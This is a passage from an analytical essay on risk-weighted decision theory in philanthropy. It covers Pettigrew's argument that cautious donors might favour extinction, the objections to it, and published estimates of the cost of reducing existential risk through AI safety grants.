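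Part of the theory's support comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is more than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second means it is less. No utilities can satisfy both inequalities. But both preferences fit Buchak's formula if r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the money in millions. The sure million is then worth 1 and the lottery about 0.99. In the second choice, the $5 million gamble is worth about 0.022 and the $1 million gamble about 0.012.

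### How mild caution can favour extinction

Suppose Pettigrew's donor has the risk function r(p) = p^1.5. She would value a 50% chance of saving 100 lives as much as saving 35 for certain, which is cautious but not bizarre. The table shows what a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth to her and to a risk-neutral donor, in millions of happy years.

| Effect of the gift | Risk-neutral | r(p) = p^1.5 |
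|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

The signs are reversed for the Quiet End Foundation, so the cautious donor gives it her money. She ranks doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

The ranking changes mainly because the happy future is so unlikely. The donor's extra concern about misery matters far less, since it increases the loss by only half. When the chance of the best outcome is one in 100,000, this risk function gives a small increase in that chance less than half a percent of its full weight. This cancels the happy future's advantage of being a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. A donor whose caution looks mild in everyday bets can therefore be almost indifferent to a very unlikely good future. On these figures,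 the ranking switches when the exponent reaches about 1.41.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but it is much more sensitive to his other assumptions. The same donor would fund survival if the miserable future had less than about one chance in 24 million, or if the happy future were about three times as good, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give.

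The value of the middling future matters too. Pettigrew gives it a 99% chance of happening but makes it worth only as much as ten very happy years for everyone alive today. If it were worth seventy such years, the donor would fund survival. At a little over a century, so would nearly anyone whose caution is reasonable. (Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.)

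### When caution favours survival

Risk aversion more often strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes. Buchak's cautious donors, for example, chose existential insurance over the steady programme. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the case for focusing on the far future still holds under plausible kinds of risk aversion.

If extinction is the worst possible outcome, preventing it shifts probability to better outcomes, which is an improvement under any risk function that always rises with probability. Risk aversion can count against survival only if some futures in which humanity survives are worse than extinction, and whether it does depends partly on how likely those futures are.

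Suppose a happy future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a miserable future −100, and the chance of extinction is 20%. A grant lowers that chance by one percentage point without changing the ratio of happy to miserable futures. The table shows what the grant is worth. A gain of one unit in every outcome would be worth 1 to both donors.

| Share of surviving futures that are miserable | Risk-neutral | r(p) = p² |
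|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If 1% of the surviving futures are miserable, which is close to Pettigrew's ratio of miserable to happy futures, caution raises the grant's value by more than half. The cautious donor prefers extinction only if more than about 41% of the surviving futures are miserable, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral donor. Unlike in Pettigrew's case, the happy future is likely here.

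Caution also gives a donor less reason to pay for survival when extinction is likely. With no miserable futures and a 60% chance of extinction, the grant is worth only about 0.8 to the cautious donor, because survival is now the unlikely good outcome. Buchak similarly notes that extremely cautious donors might prefer a programme that slightly improves every outcome, including the worst, to insurance that makes the worst outcome less likely but still possible.

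*Choosing a future for humanity*, a 2021 blog post, presents a simpler version of the argument that omits the starting probabilities. The possible futures are extinction, a trillion happy lives and a trillion miserable ones. The Happy Future Fund makes the happy future 0.0002 percentage points more likely and the miserable one 0.0001 points more likely. The Quiet End Foundation makes each of them 0.0001 points less likely. The post concludes that even slightly risk-averse donors will choose extinction. But a donor who squares probabilities will do so only if the happy future starts out less than twice as likely as extinction, and a less cautious donor will do so only if the happy future is even less likely than that.

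### Preventing the miserable future directly

A donor who fears a miserable future can try to prevent it without ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest working on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming.

For the cautious donor in Pettigrew's model, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation adds value equal to 15.2 million happy years by making misery less likely, but subtracts 6.3 million by also making the better futures less likely. A charity that turned miserable futures into middling ones would avoid that loss, so she would prefer it even if it reduced the risk of misery by only about 60% as much.

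Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a quiet end is possible. Voluntary extinction would require everybody to stop having children, with no accidental births. Other ways of hastening extinction, such as developing weapons for a future war or rushing to build advanced AI, could leave survivors in a worse world, so the donor would have increased the risk she most wanted to reduce. Advanced AI, for example, might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

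### Splitting donations and unknown odds

Buchak's conclusions about charitable giving are less dramatic. She considers a donor with $200 and two charities, each equally likely to do one or two units of good per $100. Both charities have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral donor has no reason to split the money. For a risk-averse donor with r(p) = p², giving it all to one charity is worth 2.5 units. An even split is worth about 2.6 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if it is certain that exactly one of them will do two units.

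This assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Once the donor takes the rest of the world into account, she may do better to give everything to one charity. For example, one charity might protect against a danger that already exists, or the other might already receive large donations from other people.

Ambiguity can also be a reason to split the money. Suppose that under one scientific model, the first charity has a 25% chance of doing the larger amount of good and the second has a 75% chance, and that under a rival model these chances are swapped. The donor doesn't know which model is right, but an even split has an expected value of exactly 3 units under both. If the chances of the two charities are unrelated, splitting doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

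Buchak finds that when donors compare existential insurance with a steady programme, risk aversion favours the insurance and ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme. If the ambiguity-averse donor in the earlier example, who preferred the steady programme, is also risk-averse and squares probabilities, the insurance is worth about 1.2 units to her and the steady programme 0.8. If she were less risk-averse, she could still choose the steady programme.

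### Whose caution should count?

So far the donor has used her own attitude to risk, but the gamble affects everybody. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitudes, those of the people they want to help, or some objectively correct attitude. She has argued elsewhere that someone choosing for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless they know the person's attitude is different.

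Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because a tiny chance that somebody is very cautious shouldn't settle the matter. He proposes that when a choice might harm other people, the person making it should combine those people's attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a dangerous slope. The leader has no time to consult the others, but she knows that five want to go on and three want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If most people are cautious, he argues, the same principle might require even a risk-neutral philanthropist to fund the Quiet End Foundation.

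Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of everybody's risk functions, but even on his own numbers this may not favour extinction. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and the rest square probabilities. The average then favours extinction only if the risk-neutral people receive less than about 2% of the total weight. Above that, the full probability they give the rare happy future dominates the average. Buchak also notes that many people are cautious in general but drawn to small chances of large gains, which would favour survival further.

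Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest another explanation for the climbers case, which is that the leader may just need to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that the principle can contradict itself when a choice determines who will exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who would be timid and face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who would be bold and certain to have a satisfactory life. The timid child would have preferred the safe option and the bold child the gamble, so whichever child the couple have, that child's attitude implies that they should have had the other.

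### Mogensen's objection

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk at all. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each with a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both square probabilities, so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Pettigrew's method applies their shared risk function to total welfare. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so the method recommends the flip against both people's wishes.

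Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory aimed at the greatest total welfare will sometimes overrule everybody in this way. Mogensen accepts this. He argues only that respect for people's attitudes can't be the reason for doing something they all reject, not that flipping the coin is wrong.

The alternative is to work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the results. This respects both people's wishes, but it sometimes selects an option that is certain to produce less total welfare than another. That rules it out for a donor who cares only about how good the world is.

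It also fails when different people might exist. Mogensen thinks that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, so a gamble has no defined value for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes. One possible fix is to calculate the value for each member of a possible population, assuming that this population exists, then add up these values and apply the risk function to the totals. He tests this on two gambles, G and H, which have three equally likely states and differ only in what happens to Csaba in the third.

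| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | never exists (G) or 1 (H) |

Under G, each state has a different population and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. With r(p) = p², G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.7. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the rule treats those states as a single event. Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba's even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. The total for that event is 5.25, compared with 10 in each of those states under G, so H is worth only about 4.6. The rule therefore ranks H below G, although H only adds a person whose life is worth living.

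A donor could instead count only the attitudes to risk of people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out nearly everybody in the far future. Mogensen says he knows of no method that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies, though he hasn't proved that none exists. His objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's other argument, which relies on the philanthropist's own caution rather than other people's.

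### Which premise to reject

Pettigrew expects many readers to treat his conclusion as a reductio, a result so absurd that one of the premises must be false. He thinks they will blame the assumption that only the goodness of outcomes matters, or the theory of what makes outcomes good. He doesn't take a side.

They could also blame risk-weighted expected utility. Much of the theory's appeal is that it fits the cautious choices people make, as in Allais's example. But few people would end the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of a miserable future when a wonderful one was a hundred times as likely. Pettigrew himself has opposed the theory, and Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies to arguments by him and Rachael Briggs that only people who maximise expected utility are rational.

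Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another awkward result. Two planets, one of them ours, have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias; otherwise both will become dystopias. We can end civilisation on ours now, or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting us end it on both. Let a utopia be worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. A donor who squares probabilities values ending both civilisations at 0, ending only ours at −2 and waiting at −15.5. She therefore prefers ending ours now to waiting for a chance to end both, even though she would rather end both than only ours. This happens because the chance of ending both adds a middle outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

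Expected utility also conflicts with common sense here. On Pettigrew's figures, a risk-neutral donor would let a million children die to raise the probability of the long happy future by one in 100 billion. That increase is worth 100 million happy years in expectation, more than the roughly 70 million years the children would have lived between them. Both rules' conclusions depend on valuing the long happy future at 10¹⁹ happy years, so a reader who finds both conclusions absurd has reason to doubt that figure before giving up either rule.

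## The price of lowering existential risk through AI safety grants

Pettigrew stipulates how much a large gift changes the chance of extinction, but donors who fund AI safety have to estimate it. Published estimates imply prices from about $2 million to $30 billion per basis point of risk reduction, and the most commonly repeated range is $100 million to $1 billion. If that range is right, a $1,000 donation has between one chance in ten billion and one in a billion of averting an existential catastrophe, and in expectation it saves present lives more cheaply than the best malaria charities. But every estimate depends on a guess about how much safety work lowers the risk, and defensible guesses can differ a thousandfold.

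### Worth and price

Lowering existential risk by a basis point can be worth far more than it costs. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair gave him at least $6,000 of value, but he had no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost under $500. He suspects that confusion between worth and price has inflated the value people put on existential-risk projects. SoGive commissioned the piece a few years before he published it.

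A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to compare both in lives saved. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, lowering existential risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. In July 2026, people comparing charities still used about $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's top charities, as in the discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, which presents a website ranking philanthropists by the good their donations do. Saving 800,000 people at that rate would cost $4 billion, so by this count AI safety saves more lives per dollar in expectation if a basis point costs less than that. At the $2,000 per life in Coefficient Giving's illustration, the limit would be $1.6 billion.

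A donor who has settled on existential risk should look for grants that reduce it at the lowest price per basis point. NunoSempere offers two limits for judging that price. For the lower one, he reasons that it would be a good outcome if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. He puts the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%. Dividing the middle of the first range by the middle of the second gives $4.9 million per basis point, and his full calculation gives $5.4 million. He thinks funders should eagerly accept anything that cheap.

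His upper limit comes from an imaginary project that completely prevents an otherwise certain catastrophe. It employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, paying each $20,000 to $200,000 a year. With 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years, the project costs about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk it removes. He would reject any grant that costs more than about $3 billion per basis point, because humanity could reduce risk for less even with an enormous and clumsy effort.

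### Dividing a field's effect by its cost

The simplest way to estimate a price is from the top down. One guesses how much the whole field of AI safety has lowered the risk, then divides what the field has cost by that number. NunoSempere prefers this to estimating what a single researcher achieves, because the probabilities for one person are too small to have any feeling for. He uses four ranges:

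- The field has lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It contains 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked in it for 3 to 7 years on average.

At the geometric midpoint of each range, about 1,700 people have worked for 4.6 years at just over $100,000 a year. That comes to roughly $810 million for a risk reduction of 14 basis points, or $58 million per basis point. His simulation, which draws each input from a probability distribution, gives a median of $27 million per basis point and a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

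A risk-neutral donor needs to know the average number of basis points a dollar buys, not the median price of a basis point. Suppose a basis point is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. A gift of $1 billion then buys either 1,000 basis points or one, an average of about 500, so the donor effectively pays about $2 million each. She can ignore the average of the two prices, which is about $500 million. In NunoSempere's simulation, the average price is $94 billion because the field achieved almost nothing for its money in a few simulated cases. But a million dollars buys 0.136 basis points on average, which works out at $7.4 million each.

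A risk-neutral donor should act as though the price were about a quarter of the median, because of the optimistic cases. Ambiguity aversion doesn't necessarily make her much more cautious. If she puts three-quarters of the weight on the worst end of the range and a quarter on the best, the price she should act on is still about $7 million, because the best end is nearly 700 times better than the worst.

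Other top-down estimates count people rather than dollars. To convert them, I assume $150,000 per person per year, the top of NunoSempere's range, although SoGive's editors suspected that the true cost might be higher. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a forum post from April 2026, has a central case in which 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. That is an expected reduction of 250 basis points for $1.9 billion, or $7.5 million per basis point. In the post's cautious case, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. That is one basis point for $30 billion, 4,000 times the price in the central case.

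Jurkovic published several models in 2023 that measure risk in microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. In one, raising the workforce from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk steadily by 10 percentage points, so each extra career averts about 10 microdooms. In another, each recruit adds less than the one before, and the next career averts 49. If a ten-year career costs $1.5 million, the first model implies a price of $15 million per basis point of risk reduction, and the second implies $3 million.

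### Multiplying probabilities

A second method multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the share of catastrophes that a given sum would avert. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, for example, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the risk by at least 0.001%, or a tenth of a basis point. At that rate, reducing it by a full basis point would cost at most $10 billion.

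Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose low values for both the probability of catastrophe, p, and the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would avert, 1%. If the 1% is held fixed, lowering the risk by one basis point costs $10 million divided by p. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which gives a price of $2.6 billion. Specialists put it at 3%, which gives $333 million. At 20%, the price is $50 million. Donors can look up forecasts of p, although these disagree widely, but they have nothing comparable for the 1%. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

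Their asteroid example shows how much a high baseline risk matters. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $71 million. Their estimate of the survey's effect implies a price of up to $20 trillion per basis point, 2,000 times their price for AI safety. Nobody can count averted AI catastrophes the way astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, but large asteroids are so unlikely to hit Earth that finding them barely changes the total risk.

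NunoSempere also quotes the default settings of a model by Rethink Priorities, in which $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which looks like a slip, since 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points and those inputs give $133 million to $333 million per basis point. As he notes, the model was meant to illustrate how to compare hypothetical projects, not to set a funding threshold.

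### Asking people who make grants

The most influential figure came from judgement. In November 2021, Linch Zhang asked in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* how much effective altruists should pay to reduce existential risk by a basis point. He said he would fund a project at about $100 million if the estimate behind it was resilient, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. He leaned weakly against funding a project at $1 billion, but would still pay for research into the idea. He opposed projects that cost much more than $10 billion.

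Zhang noticed that people changed their minds about whether one project was worth funding without learning anything important about it. He took the price implied by that project as a sign of the funding threshold, then adjusted it for his own possible bias and for how much money the movement might have in future. A friend reached slightly lower figures by dividing the available money by the remaining risk and adjusting for falling returns.

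In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off the cuff and that he worried about others building on them, which some had already done. By then he thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa derived prices for effective altruist projects from Zhang's answer. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a 2022 forum post, gives a general funding bar of $125 to $1,250 per present life saved, which is Zhang's range divided by 800,000. Its separate AI safety figure of $375 per life corresponds to $300 million per basis point.

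*Introducing Impact List* describes more recent cost estimates, which its author made largely with language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models relied heavily on existing effective altruist research. The default price for AI safety is $1.2 million per microdoom, or $120 million per basis point. David Denkenberger, who works on food supplies for global disasters, commented in 2026 that this agreed fairly well with papers from about 2021, which had a median of $2.5 million per microdoom for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a model that summarises earlier estimates will tend to produce similar ones.

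### The prices in one table

The last two columns convert each price into dollars per life saved, counting only people alive today, and into the chance that a $1,000 donation averts the catastrophe. Both assume that the donation does no harm.

| Estimate | Year | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per present life | Chance from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $20 billion | $25,000 | 1 in 200 billion |
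| *The Case for Strong Longtermism* | 2021 | at most $10 billion | at most $12,500 | at least 1 in 100 billion |
| Zhang | 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 billion |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | 2022 | $300 million | $375 | 1 in 3 billion |
| Jurkovic | 2023 | $3 million to $15 million | $4 to $19 | 1 in 31 million to 1 in 150 million |
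| Rethink Priorities, corrected | 2023 | $133 million to $333 million | $167 to $417 | 1 in 1.3 billion to 1 in 3.3 billion |
| NunoSempere | 2026, written earlier | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,560 | 1 in 18 million to 1 in 12.5 billion |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 2026 | $7.5 million to $30 billion | $9 to $37,500 | 1 in 75 million to 1 in 300 billion |
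| *Introducing Impact List* | 2026 | $120 million | $150 | 1 in 1.2 billion |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point reduction in existential risk. This was a deliberately conservative price for research into faster responses to new pathogens, which could absorb a great deal of money if a funder ran out of better options. Open Philanthropy thought at the time that AI safety was cheaper.

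Estimates from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year in the area. Redwood Research alone is now funded by a $36 million grant. The 2026 estimates still differ, and the only one that gives a single figure falls within the range Zhang guessed five years earlier.

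### What a donor gets for $1,000

A donor's chance of averting the catastrophe is her gift divided by the price of a basis point, multiplied by 0.0001. At $100 million per basis point, $1,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of a basis point, or one chance in a billion. Redwood's $36 million would buy about one chance in 28,000 at that price, or one in 280,000 at $1 billion.

These odds are long, but far better than Evie's one in a trillion trillion. For her odds to be right, a basis point would have to cost 10²³ dollars, a hundred trillion times the top of Zhang's range. One in a billion may still be too small to act on, but that is a separate question about how to treat small probabilities.

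At the same prices, AI safety grants cost $125 to $1,250 per expected life saved among people alive today, compared with about $5,000 for malaria nets. Even the highest cost in NunoSempere's range, $1,560 per life, is lower than the cost for nets. A risk-neutral donor would therefore prefer AI safety even if she didn't care about future generations. A donor who is averse to risk in the difference she makes may still choose nets.

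Counting lives saved makes AI safety look somewhat better than counting years of life does, because nets mostly save small children while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. The number of years saved also depends on when extinction would happen. In its cautious case, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that extinction comes in 30, so preventing it gives each of them only ten more years. For 8.3 billion people, lowering the risk by a basis point then saves an expected 8.3 million years of life. If that reduction costs $100 million to $1 billion, each year costs $12 to $120. If saving a child from malaria adds about 37 healthy years, nets cost about $135 a year, barely more than AI safety at the top of the range. In the post's central case, people have 60 years left and extinction comes in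 ten, so AI safety costs only $2.40 to $24 per year of life.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an older analysis that also ignored future generations, estimated a much higher cost of about $10,000 per year of life saved. That is more than the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than rich countries spend on healthcare at the margin. The case for funding AI safety based on present lives alone therefore depends on recent, lower cost estimates.

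### No results to learn from

Funders can't measure the effect of an AI safety grant on extinction risk the way a malaria charity can measure the effect of nets, by comparing villages with and without them. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation lowers extinction risk by so much". Michael Dickens replied that anyone could produce one by making up numbers for the uncertain inputs, but that readers would disagree about those inputs and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should try it more often.

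Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, pointed out that such estimates go out of date quickly. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years from start to publication. In AI safety, a line of research can become popular and fall out of favour within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of an organisation that works with one political party. Others in the discussion mentioned that the field is small and tight-knit, so people are reluctant to publish criticism of each other. Longview Philanthropy does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

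Some donors try to forecast outcomes they can check. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, from August 2026, reports an AI system's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals, each with and without a grant. The system forecast a 39% chance that 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US would back the campaign group ControlAI's statements by the end of 2028, rising to 70% with a grant of $1 million. It forecast a 46% chance that at least two outside safety organisations would use or extend the research group Timaeus's methods, rising to only 49% with a grant of $589,000. The author works for the company that makes the forecasting tool, and nobody will know how good the forecasts are until the deadline passes.

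Even accurate forecasts of this kind don't cover how much success would lower existential risk. At $100 million per basis point, ControlAI's $1 million grant should avert one microdoom. Since the grant raises the chance of success by 31 percentage points, success would have to lower existential risk by about 3.2 microdooms. The donor still has to judge whether the support of 250 parliamentarians would do that.

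The same gap affects policy. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers. The paper compares fixed dates for development with a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Under fixed dates, the risk depends on how productive safety research is, whereas under a cap, the length of development depends on it. Gan calls this productivity "one number that nobody knows". Even a company that knows exactly how much it spends on safety research is therefore little better able than a donor to say how much that spending reduces risk.

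### Safety work that raises the risk

Every price in the table is based on the assumption that the work helps. NunoSempere considers whether the AI safety community as a whole has done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. People connected to the rationalist movement, from which much of the field grew, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the success of those companies attracted imitators. He regards technical research as relatively harmless and models only its benefits. He also suggests that any harm from attracting attention to AI may already be done.

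Technical research can do harm too. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how research that makes AI systems follow instructions also makes them more useful, so companies deploy them more readily. If making AI safe is very hard, some systems that look safe enough to deploy will be unsafe. The danger is smaller if failures come gradually and people can learn from them.

A modest chance of harm can change the price a great deal. Suppose a $100,000 grant has a 60% chance of averting 3 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 2. In expectation it averts one microdoom, which works out to $10 million per basis point. If the chance of helping is only 45%, the grant averts a quarter of a microdoom and the price rises to $40 million. At 40% it averts nothing, and no amount of money spent this way would lower the risk by a basis point. A donor who is fairly sure that a grant does something useful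 may still not know whether its net price is $10 million or infinite.

### Falling returns

A donor needs to know what the next dollar does, rather than the average effect found by dividing the whole field's effect by its size. According to a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different*, if 1,000 people have some chance of averting disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, so the second 500 add less than the first.

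Jurkovic's model with falling returns shows how large the gap can be. It assumes that N people lower the risk by

0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

With 350 people, the field reduces risk by about 10 percentage points in total, an average of 290 microdooms each, but the next recruit averts only 49. Once the field has 2,000 people, roughly its size by recent estimates, one more averts about 9. At $1.5 million per career, the price of reducing risk by a basis point therefore rises from $3 million to $17 million, even with no change in the danger or the quality of the research.

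With this kind of curve, each doubling of the field lowers the risk by the same amount, so the price of the next basis point doubles too. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* thought this the most likely pattern, perhaps after an early period of rising returns. Another doubted that the easy work comes first in a field that has yet to settle on its basic approach. An early draft by Greaves and MacAskill used one price for every budget, which neither view supports. *Against longtermism* quotes the passage, in which a donor called Shivani gives $10,000 to AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001% and that the effect is roughly proportional to the amount. Her gift then has one chance in ten billion of averting the catastrophe. With a quadrillion lives to come, they count that as an expected 100,000 lives saved.

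For a donor as small as Shivani, it is a reasonable approximation to treat risk reduction as proportional to the amount given, as long as the calculation uses the current price. The approximation fails for very large sums. *Introducing Impact List* acknowledges that its estimates don't yet separate the average effect of money from the effect of the next dollar, so the estimates treat a billionaire's last grant in a field as being as valuable per dollar as the first.

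### How long a rescued world lasts

Shivani's estimate of 100,000 lives depends almost entirely on people who have not been born. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that such calculations overestimate how much future value is at stake. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he says that once these calculations are corrected, preventing malaria might do more good than some of the work now justified on the grounds of existential risk.

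One of his objections is that a grant lowers the risk for a limited period and leaves later dangers in place. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. If humanity survives this century, it will last 1/r centuries on average, including this one, or five centuries if r is 20%. For a future confined to Earth, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses 10 billion lives per century over 10,000 centuries, or 100 trillion lives, so lowering this century's risk by one basis point saves 10 billion lives in expectation. With five centuries, it saves 5 million, one two-thousandth as many.

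The more dangerous people think each century is, the less humanity gains, on their view, by surviving this one. If r were 50%, the average gain would be only two centuries. A high risk is easier to lower by a basis point, as the asteroid comparison showed, but each basis point is worth less if the risk stays high. The usual reply is that the present period is exceptionally dangerous and humanity will be much safer afterwards. Thorstad regards this as speculation without the kind of evidence that first impressed him about effective altruism. He also objects to estimating future populations from how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, because accounting for how populations actually change can give very different totals.

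*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the effects of any action fade over time. It endorses the Rethink Priorities model's exclusion of effects after the year 3023. At 10 billion lives per century, that cut-off limits the benefit of reducing extinction risk by one basis point to about 10 million lives.

These corrections remove the astronomical numbers, but they don't by themselves favour malaria nets. Saving five million lives for $100 million to $1 billion costs $20 to $200 per life. Nets, at $5,000 per life, would be more cost-effective only if reducing existential risk by one basis point cost more than $25 billion. And the calculation for people alive today doesn't depend on how long the future lasts.

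Thorstad's doubts about the price are more damaging to Zhang's estimate. He thinks that existential risk is not very high and that the projects donors fund against it are not particularly effective. He also thinks some have done harm, because lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash that made it harder to regulate deepfakes, fraud and military uses of AI. If he is right, the price may be far above Zhang's range, or the grants may not lower the risk at any price.

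### What a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from what people would pay to stay alive. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces it. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. The exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

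He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify government spending to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

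Jones's figures estimate what reducing the risk is worth. At $10 million per life, a one-basis-point reduction is worth $340 billion to the roughly 340 million Americans alone, hundreds of times the price in most of the table. That doesn't mean a donor should pay that much for it, or that the next grant is a bargain. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, far more than the AI safety field has ever had to spend, and nobody knows what a basis point would cost at that scale.

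Governments and donors also have different alternatives. A comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that $10 million is about 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save a life. A government can't protect its own citizens by buying mosquito nets for another country, so it could reasonably pay $100 billion to lower their risk by a basis point. A donor who cares equally about everyone could save 20 million people with the same money, 25 times the 800,000 present lives that a basis point reduction in existential risk would save in expectation.

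## Twelve hypothetical $100 million projects under different attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral donor can compare existential-risk projects by their cost per basis point of risk reduced, but a risk-averse donor also needs to know how each one might fail. Of two projects with the same cost per basis point, one might nearly always help a little, while the other usually does nothing and sometimes makes a catastrophe more likely. In 2023 Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects that differ in this way. She compared them with the Against Malaria Foundation's nets and with campaigns for farmed animals, first by expected value and then under several kinds of risk aversion.

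She counted only the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until her grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren die, and assumed that population and quality of life would stay close to today's. A donor can therefore use her results without deciding how long humanity will last. Four inputs describe each project:

- The chance that it has any effect on existential risk is 20% or 90%.
- The chance that an effect, if there is one, is good is 55% or 90%.
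- A backfire is at least 10% as large as a success would have been, and at most 60% or 100% as large.
- A success removes somewhere between half a basis point and 1,000 basis points of risk per $1 billion spent.

The table combines the first two inputs into the chances that a project lowers or raises the risk.

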